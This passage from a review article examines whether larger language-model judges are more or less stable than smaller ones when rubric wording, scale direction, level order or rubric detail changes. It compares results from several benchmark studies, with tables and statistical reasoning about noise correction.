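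*JudgeSense* has four tasks. The judge labels a statement as correct or incorrect (factuality), picks the passage that better answers a medical query (relevance), picks the better of two chatbot responses (preference), and rates a summary from 1 to 5 (coherence). One of the five wordings of the coherence prompt is "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)". None of the five defines coherence or describes the scores from 2 to 4, so the rubric is vague.

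Coherence was the least stable task, with an average ΔJSS of −0.181, compared with −0.057 for factuality, −0.045 for preference and −0.034 for relevance. Seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, and models from one company share much of their training. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the losses on coherence and factuality reliably exceeded 0.02.

Much of the difference came from the scale, since a judge with five scores to choose from can be inconsistent in more ways than a judge with two. Merging scores 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low" reduced the average loss on coherence to 0.074, which was still the largest of the four but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most disagreements on the five-point scale were by a single point.

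Even people lose some agreement when instructions change. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave ten human annotators and five judge models the same reworded instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of scores. The annotators reached 0.80. The models reached 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same and averaged 0.40 when it changed, though the paper's text gives a lower overall figure of 0.24. The five models come from different families, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of model size.

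Scale width cannot explain all of the instability in that study. Average kappas were between 0.26 and 0.39 for yes/no questions about dialogue quality, but 0.69 for five-point ratings of whether a source text supports an answer. Judges seem steadier when they can check a criterion against a text, as Subasic and colleagues also suggest.

However, the reworded prompts may not have been fully equivalent. One prompt uses the word "understandable", and its paraphrase uses "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct explanation might be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Annotators who compared pairs of prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. A changed score may therefore mean that the judge responded to a real difference in meaning. A more capable judge might do so more often, and its scores would then look less stable even though it was following its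 instructions more closely.

Other studies have the same problem. Yagubyan ran two prompts 20 times each on ten questions and found that the majority verdict sometimes differed between them, but one of his prompts also added step-by-step instructions. The wordings in *JudgeSense* are closer to each other, although nobody has independently checked that its forty pairs of instructions are equivalent. An earlier version, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, included a factuality prompt in which "no" meant that the statement was accurate, so a judge that answered both wordings correctly counted as inconsistent.

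### The Qwen3 size ladder in *JudgeSense*

The benchmark includes three sizes of Qwen3, all from the same generation and run with the same output length limit. The table shows ΔJSS for each size. Dashes mark results with repeat agreement below 0.90.

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.060 | −0.042 | −0.044 |
| Coherence | – | – | −0.272 |
| Relevance | −0.032 | −0.004 | −0.036 |
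| Preference | – | −0.050 | −0.027 |

Stability did not rise or fall steadily with model size on either task with results for all three models. On relevance, the middle model was the most stable, and the smallest and largest lost almost the same amount of agreement. On factuality, the 95% confidence intervals of all three models overlap.

The raw figures don't support the trend suggested by the excluded coherence results. Those results were −0.168 for the 8B model and −0.204 for the 14B model. Together with the 32B model's −0.272, they appear to show sensitivity rising steadily with judge size, as the worry about larger judges predicts. Each cell below gives the raw agreement between wordings, then the agreement between identical prompts.

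| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.852 / 0.912 | 0.888 / 0.930 | 0.952 / 0.996 |
| Coherence | 0.560 / 0.728 | 0.576 / 0.780 | 0.704 / 0.976 |
| Relevance | 0.870 / 0.908 | 0.932 / 0.960 | 0.952 / 0.992 |
| Preference | 0.769 / 0.827 | 0.869 / 0.912 | 0.954 / 0.996 |

(For relevance and preference, subtracting these figures does not give exactly the ΔJSS above, because the researchers calculated it from only one of the two orders in which they presented the options.)

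On every task, larger models gave more consistent verdicts, both when the wording changed and when the same prompt was repeated. On coherence, the 8B model gave a different score in 27% of identical repeats, which leaves much less room for wording to have a further effect. The larger model's bigger corrected loss is not good evidence that it is more sensitive to wording.

These results also contradict Biskupski and Kleber's finding that smaller judges are more repeatable. Part of the reason is that Bellibatlu and colleagues counted output as disagreement when formatting problems made it unusable. This happened in 11.2% of the 8B model's preference gradings and 8.2% of its relevance gradings, compared with 0% and 0.7% for the 32B model.

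They conclude only that parameter count did not predict stability within one model family on their tasks. They note that the ladder of model sizes behind this conclusion is least complete for the smaller models, whose noise more often makes the result unreadable. They had planned a second ladder with the 20B and 120B versions of gpt-oss, but the free service was too slow to finish it. They also left out three flagship models because of cost, so the study provides little evidence about the largest judges.

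The full results include two other comparisons that avoid the problem of noisy small models, since all four Llama models involved had repeat agreement of at least 0.926 on every task.

| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.114 | −0.332 | −0.072 | −0.058 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.048 | −0.220 | −0.046 | −0.015 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.102 | −0.330 | −0.070 | −0.131 |
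| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.080 | −0.222 | −0.022 | −0.058 |

In both pairs, the larger model lost less agreement on all four tasks, including the vague coherence rating. Neither pair isolates the effect of size, because Llama 3.1 and 3.3 are different releases, and Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion parameters per token, although Maverick has many more experts. Several of the differences are also within the margin of error. Still, if larger judges were more sensitive to the wording of vague rubrics, the larger models should have lost more agreement.

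The withdrawn version of *JudgeSense* claimed that the newest models were the least consistent. In the new data, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest Gemini model tested, was the most stable of the 16 judges with readable results on all four tasks. Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about newer models from this, because models released at different times also differ in company, size and training.

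### Reversing the scale

Chanwoo Kim and colleagues changed the numbers on the scale and kept the criteria the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, seven judges graded the same responses on a normal scale, where 5 means excellent, and a reversed one, where 1 means excellent. To compare the two, Kim and colleagues converted each reversed score $s$ to $6 - s$, or to $11 - s$ on a ten-point scale. A judge that follows the rubric gives an excellent response a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one, which converts to 5.

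The judges also graded everything a second time under the normal scale. The reversal deficit is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}},$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the agreement between the two normal runs and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run. A larger positive number means that reversal did more damage, which is the opposite of the sign convention in *JudgeSense*.

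On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 had similar agreement across the two scales before the correction, at 0.808 and 0.819. But self-agreement under the normal scale was 0.977 for Gemma and only 0.862 for GPT-5.4. Subtracting agreement across scales from self-agreement gives a deficit of 0.169 for Gemma and about 0.04 for GPT-5.4. Gemma was the second most robust of the seven judges by raw agreement but sixth by deficit.

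Kim and colleagues take this as proof that raw agreement is misleading. They are right, but the corrected comparison may also mislead, because noise in GPT-5.4's scores can shrink its deficit, just as Haiku's noise can in the agent harness. GPT-5.4's repeat agreement on SummEval is below the 0.90 that *JudgeSense* requires. Gemma's repeat agreement was at least 0.911 on all five benchmarks, and it had the largest deficit of the four open-weight judges on each one. Gemma's larger deficit probably comes partly from a real dependence on the scale's numbers, and may also come partly from its changes being easier to detect.

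The study includes two sizes of Qwen3.5, and the larger model had the larger deficit on four of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.027 | 0.049 |
| BiGGen-Bench | 0.053 | 0.064 |
| MT-Bench (ten-point scale) | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| JudgeBench | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.063 |

This is the clearest result against larger judges among the studies of rewording and renumbering, but the differences are small, at most 0.033 in either direction. The 27B model's repeat agreement was below 0.90 on every benchmark, and only 0.643 on MT-Bench, so its deficits may be understated. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 10 billion parameters per token, fewer than the smaller model's 27 billion.

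The reversed rubric explicitly defines 1 as excellent. A judge that still gives an excellent response a 5 is failing to apply that definition, presumably because it learned from many scales on which higher numbers are better. Over-interpretation means adding to the rubric, so even a large and reliable difference here would not show it.

The deficits vary with the kind of criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were most affected when rating coherence or relevance, and least affected when checking whether the source supported the summary's claims. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges have to construct their own standard for holistic criteria, which leaves more room for habits about numbers. But GPT-5.4 had its largest SummEval deficit on the factual check, and safety was among the most affected capabilities on BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria are fairly explicit. The researchers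 say that finding the cause would require rewriting the rubrics while keeping the tasks the same.

They also checked whether the reversed scale was harder to use consistently. GPT-4o-mini repeated its own score 90.2% of the time under the normal scale and 86.6% under the reversed one, but its scores matched across the two scales only 65.0% of the time. That is 25.2 points below the normal scale's repeat rate and 23.4 points below the average of the two repeat rates, so extra noise explains little of the gap.

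Averaging a score from the normal scale with one from the reversed scale, converted back to the normal direction, slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. But averaging any two runs can help by reducing noise. In 20 tests, combining the two directions never clearly beat both averaging two normal runs and averaging two reversed runs.

### Reordering and relabelling the score levels

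Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made smaller changes to the rubric. They listed the score levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals. The description of each level stayed the same, and higher grades still meant better answers. They ran the models at temperature 0 and counted how many scores differed from those under the usual rubric.

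The five judges included Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. When the levels ran from 5 down to 1, 46.22% of the 8B model's scores on BiGGen Bench changed, compared with 28.56% of the 32B model's. The table gives the share of scores that changed for each kind of edit, with the 8B model first.

| Change to the rubric | BiGGen Bench | FLASK | MT Bench | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels from 5 to 1 | 46.2% / 28.6% | 32.2% / 25.5% | 40.3% / 29.4% | 44.1% / 34.1% |
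| Levels in random order | 34.9% / 26.1% | 36.8% / 29.6% | 35.3% / 33.4% | 34.4% / 27.8% |
| Letter grades | 30.5% / 25.1% | 28.4% / 24.3% | 36.9% / 28.4% | 28.4% / 29.1% |
| Roman numerals | 33.0% / 28.9% | 34.4% / 28.4% | 40.3% / 51.9% | 30.9% / 30.9% |

The larger model changed fewer scores in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The main exception was Roman numerals on MT Bench, where it changed more than half of its scores. Li and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable judges tend to be more robust and recommend them for important evaluations.

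Most of these changes were small. On BiGGen Bench with the levels from 5 to 1, Qwen3 8B's scores moved by 0.53 points on average, or about 1.15 points among the 46% that changed. The judge got no worse at ranking answers, as its rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522.

The study also tested an edit that adds information to the prompt, an example answer worth 5 points. GPT-4o changed about 46% of its scores after this edit, compared with 16% to 28% after the cosmetic edits, which added no information. The example generally improved GPT-4o's accuracy, so at least for that judge, the larger change came from using the new information. With the example added, Qwen3 32B also changed slightly more scores than Qwen3 8B on both benchmarks that have such examples.

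Li and colleagues relied on temperature 0 to make the scores repeatable, rather than running the original prompt twice to measure each judge's noise. But in *JudgeSense*, the same two models differed greatly in how repeatable their scores were at temperature 0.

### Replacing a smaller Qwen3 judge with a larger one

The judge-replacement study by Yang and colleagues tested the longest series of Qwen3 model sizes, measuring both accuracy against human labels and sensitivity to changes in presentation. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust gain, and only on two of four datasets. The table shows how accuracy changed between the smallest and largest models.

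| Dataset | Task | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Pick the better of two answers, some designed to mislead | 0.463 | 0.678 |
| Chatbot Arena | Pick the response people preferred | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| PandaLM | Pick the better of two answers | 0.779 | 0.769 |
| Judge's Verdict | Give one answer one of three grades | 0.595 | 0.530 |

On LLMBar, most of the gain came from the first step, which raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.617. The smallest model did worse than random guessing, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

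Judge's Verdict is the closest of the four to rubric scoring, because the judge grades one answer at a time. The larger model matched the human labels less often, as would happen if it added its own requirements. But the difference could easily be chance, because the dataset has only 200 examples and the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.526 to 0.661 for the smaller model, 0.461 to 0.598 for the larger one). The labels are also uncertain, since the human graders agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.562.

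Yang and colleagues also swapped the two answers in each LLMBar pair. Qwen3 1.7B reversed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, while the more accurate MiniMax models reversed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. Across all eight judges, accuracy and reversal rate had a correlation of −0.957. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when only one answer is correct, a judge that changes its choice with the order must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that reverses 32% of its verdicts can therefore average at most 84% accuracy across both orders. The correlation is still evidence against the idea that more capable judges are generally less stable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

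Adding filler text to an answer also changed the smallest judge's verdicts more often, with a bias of 0.547 compared with roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The rule that longer answers are better is in no rubric, and this unstated rule was again strongest in a small judge.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs did little to correct such errors. One run of Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time on LLMBar, and a majority vote over five runs was right 48.2% of the time. The runs mostly made the same mistakes, even at a temperature of 0.7.

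### Why the size comparisons disagree

| Study | Models compared | What changed | Repeat noise subtracted? | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B | Wording of the instructions | Yes | No consistent pattern |
| *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* | Qwen3.5 27B and 122B | Direction of the scale | Yes | Slightly less stable on four of five benchmarks |
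| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 8B and 32B | Order and labels of the levels | No | More stable in 13 of 16 comparisons |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B to 32B, and MiniMax releases | The judge itself, and the order of the answers | No | Accuracy gains on two of four datasets, and fewer reversals in more accurate judges |

Differences in how the studies treat noise probably explain much of their disagreement. Without its correction for noise, *JudgeSense* would also have found that larger Qwen3 models were more stable, on all four tasks. With a correction, the study of rubric order might have reached a different conclusion. On the coherence task in *JudgeSense*, Qwen3 8B changed 27.2% of its scores between identical runs, and Qwen3 32B changed 2.4%. If the same rates applied to BiGGen Bench, subtracting them from 46.2% and 28.6% would leave 19.0 points for the smaller model and 26.2 for the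 larger one. The correction alone can therefore reverse the order of two judges, although these figures aren't realistic estimates, because noise depends on the prompt and the task, and subtraction understates a noisy judge's sensitivity.

The raw figure shows how many scores change after an edit to the prompt, including changes due to noise, and the larger Qwen3 models usually did better on it. The corrected figure is meant to show whether the edit caused the changes, but it is hard to interpret when the smaller model is noisy. For the Llama pairs in *JudgeSense*, where noise was low, the larger models did better on both measures for most tasks.

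The kind of change also matters. A judge has to recognise that two sentences mean the same thing to handle a paraphrase, but it has to override a strong habit to handle a reversed scale. There is no reason to expect both abilities to improve with size at the same rate. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, found that larger models were generally steadier on text under small edits such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, though with exceptions.

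The studies also differ in what the judge has to decide and what counts as a change. A wider scale reveals smaller shifts. Accuracy is different from stability, because a judge can become more accurate by changing its verdicts.

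## Removing detail from a rubric

The rewording studies changed the phrasing of an instruction but tried to keep its content the same. A more direct test is to have the same judges grade the same answers with a detailed rubric and with one that has detail removed.

The detail removed from a rubric can be a standard or a fact. As with subjective and ungrounded criteria, only a missing standard bears directly on over-interpretation, but the clearest effects found so far come from removing facts.

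### Removing the criteria, then the official answer

Lin's study of exam grading (August 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects, including mathematics, geography and Chinese. The study's cheap judges, GPT-5.6 Luna (the small tier of its family) and Claude Sonnet 5 (the middle tier), each answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers to test whether the judges could recognise the worst and best possible work.

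With the full rubric, the judges were almost interchangeable. The answer accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores and the judge for 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% was interaction, meaning a judge scored particular answers higher or lower than its general leniency would predict. Interaction is the more relevant figure, though still small, because a judge that applies an unstated requirement lowers the scores only of answers that fail it. Much of the effect would therefore appear as interaction, and little as a difference between judges.

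Six more expensive frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at the same three effort levels, graded every answer once with the full rubric. On average, each differed from the cheap judges' consensus by 0.030 to 0.039 of full marks. This is within the range for the cheap judges, each of which differed from the consensus of the others by 0.023 to 0.042.

However, the ICC was lower for the frontier judges, Sol and Opus at high effort (0.813), than for Luna and Sonnet at low effort (0.913). This difference may be due to chance, because even the full cheap panel's ICC had a 95% confidence interval of 0.815 to 0.966.

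Lin then removed detail from the rubrics for twelve of the questions, all of which had several score levels or criteria. In the first version, the judges had the official answer but no criteria or score levels. In the second, they had only the question and the answer to grade. The six cheap judges graded every sheet once under each version.

| | Full rubric | Official answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
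| ICC | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.628 |
| Change in average score, as a share of full marks | – | +0.016 | +0.074 |
| Spread between answers, relative to the full rubric | 100% | 114% | 68% |

(The spread is the median for the five questions on which the full rubric clearly separated good answers from bad ones.)

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. The gap between the judges' highest and lowest scores for the same answer grew from 0.122 to 0.145 of full marks, but the ICC did not fall. The judges evidently got most of what they needed from the official answer.

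Removing the official answer reduced the spread much more, but only on some questions. The spread was 108% of its original size on the mathematics question and 102% on one civics question. Lin explains that a judge can work out the answers to these two questions itself. On questions that a judge can check only against the official answer, the spread fell to between 30% and 36% of its original size. The judges mainly lacked facts, so this result reflects their knowledge more than how they read vague criteria.

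One result suggests that the judges applied a standard of their own. In the main study, the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. Without the rubric and the official answer to consult, the judges gave those same answers only 0.957, while they gave the models' answers more marks than before. They may have wanted something the official answers did not include, or they may have failed to recognise that those answers were correct.

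The study offers little evidence about subjective criteria. Three of the twelve questions are writing tasks for which the examining board publishes no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with no guidance. These questions gave the judges the most freedom to apply their own standards, but the six models' essays scored within 0.04 of one another however much guidance the judges had, even when the rubric had 26 levels. No human marked the essays, so it is unclear whether they were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart.

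### Lost signal and added noise

The ICC can be low because the answers get similar scores, even if the judges disagree no more than usual, as happened with the six questions without published criteria.

Suppose the disagreement between judges has a standard deviation of 0.046 of full marks. If the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, the ICC is

$$\frac{0.22^2}{0.22^2 + 0.046^2} \approx 0.96.$$

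If the answers' scores have a standard deviation of only 0.043, the same disagreement gives an ICC of about 0.47. Lin found similar values for questions with a single criterion of three or more levels (0.953) and for questions without published criteria (0.466).

When the judges lost the official answer, both things seem to have happened. If the spread fell to 68% of its former value, the variance between answers fell to 0.68², or about 46%. An ICC of 0.880 means that disagreement was originally 0.12/0.88, or 0.136 times the variance between answers. With the same amount of disagreement and less variance between answers, the ICC would have fallen to

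$$\frac{0.46}{0.46 + 0.136} \approx 0.77.$$

It actually fell to 0.628, so the variance from disagreement would have to have roughly doubled. This is only an estimate, because it applies the median spread of five questions to the whole set. But it suggests the judges separated the answers less and also agreed less about each one.

### What extra reasoning did without a rubric

Reasoning effort barely changed average scores under the full rubric, but it mattered more when the judges had no official answer. Without that answer, Luna's scores differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 of full marks at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. This improvement was twice as large as the one with the official answer.

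Some of the improvement could come from Luna's scores being more repeatable at high effort, because each judge graded only once under each version. But repeatability probably does not explain all of it, because with the full rubric Luna was about as close to the consensus at low effort (0.032) as at high effort (0.035), despite the same difference in repeatability.

More reasoning therefore brought Luna closer to the scores that the missing rubric would have produced. If capable judges tended to add arbitrary requirements, more reasoning might have moved the scores further away. But reasoning effort is not the same as model size, and the test did not include the frontier judges, so the study cannot show whether larger judges fill the gaps in a rubric differently from smaller ones.

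In the main study, the frontier judges did grade the six questions that had no published criteria. The paper gives their results only as averages over all 24 questions, so it doesn't show whether they differed more from the cheap judges on those six than on the rest. Anyone could check this with the data Lin has released.

### Medical rubrics and judges of different sizes

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared judges of different sizes with and without a rubric. For medical prompts from the HealthBench benchmark, they paired an answer that practitioners had approved with an edited version of it. The judges scored both answers from 1 to 10. A judge was right about a pair if it gave the approved answer the higher score.

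The judges graded answers with and without a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. Without it, they saw only the prompt and the answer, which is about as vague as grading instructions can be. The rubric improved accuracy at every judge size, and it helped the smaller judges most, so the accuracy gap between smaller and larger judges narrowed.

By the test described earlier, the lack of detail therefore caused part of the gap between sizes. But this does not support the worry about larger judges, because they were more accurate than the smaller ones when neither had a rubric. The larger judges applied a standard for medical answers that was closer to the practitioners' standard, so they depended less on having it written down.

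These rubrics also supply facts. For a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, one rubric requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A judge without the rubric has to know this dose, or at least recognise a dangerous one. The benefit to smaller judges may therefore come from the added medical knowledge rather than from clearer standards.

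Gunjal and colleagues partly separated these explanations by having language models write rubrics with and without a reference answer. Judges given the rubrics written without one were more accurate than judges with no rubric, but less accurate than judges given rubrics based on reference answers. So a list of criteria helps even without expert facts, although the model that writes the list can still add facts of its own.

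The team also used judges of different sizes to train models, rewarding answers that the judge scored highly. The trained models scored between 0.220 and 0.254 when the judge had no rubric, and between 0.250 and 0.279 when it had one. Gunjal and colleagues describe the second group as more tightly clustered, but its range is only slightly narrower (0.029 versus 0.034). Adding the rubric had a clearer effect with a small judge, Qwen 7B, where it raised the trained model's score by 0.047, from the lowest in the group to almost the level reached with larger judges.

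None of these comparisons measured stability.

### The graded response model

A test of subjective criteria has to add or remove standards while keeping the facts the same. Choi and colleagues came closest by giving judges short and long definitions of qualities such as naturalness. Their measure of stability is more complicated than percent agreement, and it affects how much their results can show.

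Seven judges scored text and images at temperature 0. They scored each item under four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for up to five verbs or adjectives. The researchers then fitted a graded response model, which exam designers use to estimate a student's ability from marks. Here it estimates the quality of an answer from a judge's scores:

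$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here $Y_{pj}$ is the score of answer $j$ under prompt version $p$, and $\theta_j$ is the estimated quality of the answer. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge is as likely to give a score of $k$ or higher as a lower one. The parameter $\alpha_p$ sets how sharply the judge separates answers on either side of a threshold. The curve has the same S-shape as in the Bradley–Terry model, with a threshold in place of a second text.

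Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, an answer's quality is 1, and the thresholds for scores of 3 and 4 are 0.5 and 1.5. The answer has a 73% chance of scoring at least 3 and a 27% chance of scoring at least 4, so it has a 46% chance of scoring exactly 3. Each prompt version has its own thresholds and $\alpha$, but an answer's quality is the same across all four versions.

The stability measure, $C_V$, takes three steps to calculate. For each prompt version, the researchers group the answers that got the same score and measure how much their estimated quality varies within each group. They combine these variances into one number for that version, $\bar V_p$. Finally, they divide the standard deviation of $\bar V_p$ across the four versions by its mean:

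$$C_V = \frac{\sigma_V}{\mu_V}.$$

If the four values are 0.30, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.30, $C_V$ is about 0.05. If they are 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, it is about 0.25. A lower $C_V$ means a steadier judge, and Choi and colleagues treat anything below 0.10 as acceptable.

Because $C_V$ does not measure how many scores change, it can miss a change in leniency entirely. If a paraphrase raised every score by exactly one point, the same answers would still be grouped together, and $C_V$ would be zero. $C_V$ can also rise when a judge rarely uses one of the scores, because the variance within a small group is hard to estimate.

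### Whether larger judges are steadier on text

Choi and colleagues state that larger models consistently have lower $C_V$ on text. This holds for the two Qwen3 models on SummEval, where the 235-billion-parameter model had a lower $C_V$ than the 30-billion one on all four criteria (0.09 compared with 0.17 for relevance, for example). GPT-4o also had a much lower $C_V$ than GPT-4o-mini on SummEval's fluency criterion, at 0.06 compared with 0.60.

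But their results also contradict the statement. On TopicalChat, a set of chat responses, the larger Qwen3 model's scores were less stable on four of the five criteria. Its $C_V$ for whether a response is understandable was 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the smaller model. For factual consistency on SummEval, Llama 4 Maverick had a $C_V$ of 0.25, while the smaller Llama 4 Scout had 0.07.

The Qwen3 pair deserves the most weight because both models come from the same family and generation, and the larger one uses more parameters per token (about 22 billion, compared with 3 billion). OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models, and the two Llama models use the same number of parameters per token.

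The results differ under the paper's second measure, McDonald's omega. It measures how closely the scores from the four prompt versions rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. On TopicalChat, omega was at least as high for the larger Qwen3 model as for the smaller one on every criterion. On HelpSteer-2, another set of responses, Llama Maverick was steadier than Llama Scout on all five criteria by $C_V$, but less consistent on all five by omega.

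Choi and colleagues argue that omega misses some of the variation between prompts. But $C_V$ may also reflect something other than changed scores, and they do not report what share of scores changed. A difference in $C_V$ alone is therefore weak evidence that one judge is less stable than another.

### Short and detailed definitions

Choi and colleagues then replaced the short definitions for TopicalChat with more detailed ones. The short definition of naturalness is whether the response is like something a person would naturally say. The detailed one includes instructions to consider fluency, phrasing and tone, and describes what lower and higher scores indicate. For instance, stiff or repetitive wording should get a lower score.

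The longer definitions are still subjective by Aich and colleagues' standard. They include no example responses and no explanation of what separates one score from the next. The experiment therefore compares very vague criteria with somewhat less vague ones.

They also tested versions that asked for an explanation before the scores, and versions that used a five-point scale for naturalness, coherence and engagingness. The table's first three columns show each judge's average $C_V$ over all five TopicalChat criteria, from Choi and colleagues' conference slides. The last two columns average the paper's figures for the three criteria on the five-point scale.

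| Judge | Short definitions | Detailed definitions | Detailed, with reasoning | Five points, short | Five points, detailed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
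| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

This is the best evidence so far that vague wording affects larger judges more. When the definitions became more detailed, $C_V$ fell more for the larger model in all three pairs. It fell by 0.04 for the larger Qwen3 model and 0.03 for the smaller one, by 0.11 for GPT-4o and 0.01 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.09 for Maverick and 0.01 for Scout. GPT-4o was less steady than GPT-4o-mini with short definitions but steadier with detailed ones.

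On the five-point scale, the larger model also gained more in every pair. The larger Qwen3 model fell from 0.34 to 0.17, while the smaller one barely changed. But that comparison added both reasoning and detail, and reasoning seems to matter a lot, judging by the first three columns. GPT-4o-mini's $C_V$ rose from 0.15 to 0.33 when it had to write an explanation first. The larger models may have gained more because they reason better, regardless of how vague the definitions were.

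### How far to trust the $C_V$ comparison

The largest problem is that each $C_V$ comes from only four versions of a prompt. A standard deviation estimated from four values typically has an error of about 40%. If errors on the five criteria are independent, an average $C_V$ of 0.23 is uncertain by about 0.04, as large as the improvement for the larger Qwen3 model. By the same rough calculation, none of the three differences between larger and smaller models is statistically significant. If the larger and smaller models in each pair were equally likely to do better, the larger one would do better in all three pairs one time in eight.

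The June 2026 version of the paper adds standard errors, mostly below 0.01, which are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of edits. There was only one version with typing errors, one with line breaks and one with synonyms, and different edits might have given a different result.

The new table also swaps the original's TopicalChat figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and those for Maverick and Scout. The slides match the original table. If the new table is right and the results for detailed definitions are labelled correctly, GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.23 to 0.15 and GPT-4o only from 0.16 to 0.12. The smaller GPT model would then have gained more from detail, although the Llama result would be stronger than with the original table. Much of the uncertainty about the GPT pair comes from a single $C_V$ of 0.52 for engagingness, which is listed under GPT-4o in the original table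 and under GPT-4o-mini in the new one.

The prompts, as printed in the paper, also contradict themselves. Both the short and the detailed versions set a scale of 1 to 5 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but the output format sets a scale of 1 to 3. Each judge had to resolve this contradiction without guidance. The detailed prompt is also longer, so changing a few words alters a smaller share of it. That could make every judge's scores look more stable, though it would not obviously favour the larger judges, since all of them were given the same edits.

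The pattern does not appear in the image tasks, where the judges rated generated or edited pictures and the new prompts again added both detail and reasoning. Averaged over the six criteria, $C_V$ rose from 0.58 to 0.71 for the larger Qwen3 model and from 0.43 to 0.55 for the smaller one, so both became less steady by about the same amount. It fell from 0.47 to 0.28 for Maverick and from 0.58 to 0.31 for Scout, so the smaller Llama model improved more in steadiness.

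More detail also did little to help the judges tell good responses from bad ones. Choi and colleagues measured this with marginal reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error. Replacing the short definitions with detailed ones changed marginal reliability from 0.66 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.73 to 0.71 for the larger Qwen3 model. A five-point scale raised it above 0.90 for every judge. Choi and colleagues did not report whether the detailed definitions brought scores closer to human ones.

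### Essay rubrics at three levels of detail

*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) compared scores from four models with expert scores on 12,100 English essays by second-language learners. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each graded every essay with the 375-word rubric from the original assessment, with a 78-word version of it, and with only an instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5.

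Yoshida measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The experts' published ratings were only low, medium or high, so Yoshida converted the models' scores into the same three bands. This hides smaller changes, such as a rise from 4 to 5.

Claude, GPT-4o-mini and Llama agreed more with the experts when they had a rubric, but the short version worked almost as well as the long one. The difference in agreement was less than 0.01 for Claude and Llama, and not statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini. This does not show that vagueness is harmless, because the short rubric leaves out most of the words but still describes every score level. For example, an essay gets a 3 if it covers the topic but lacks depth or clarity.

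The condition without a rubric may not have been a clean test either. The fixed part of the prompt told the judge to base its rating on "the rubric below", even when there wasn't one. This could have encouraged the models to make up criteria, although the results don't show whether they did.

Gemini's scores, by contrast, rose as the rubric became more detailed, and its agreement with the experts fell. The experts' ratings came from the same rubric, so the added detail should have brought Gemini closer to them. Yoshida suggests that Gemini may have followed a longer prompt less well. If so, its scores drifted because it failed to apply the written criteria, not because it added new ones.

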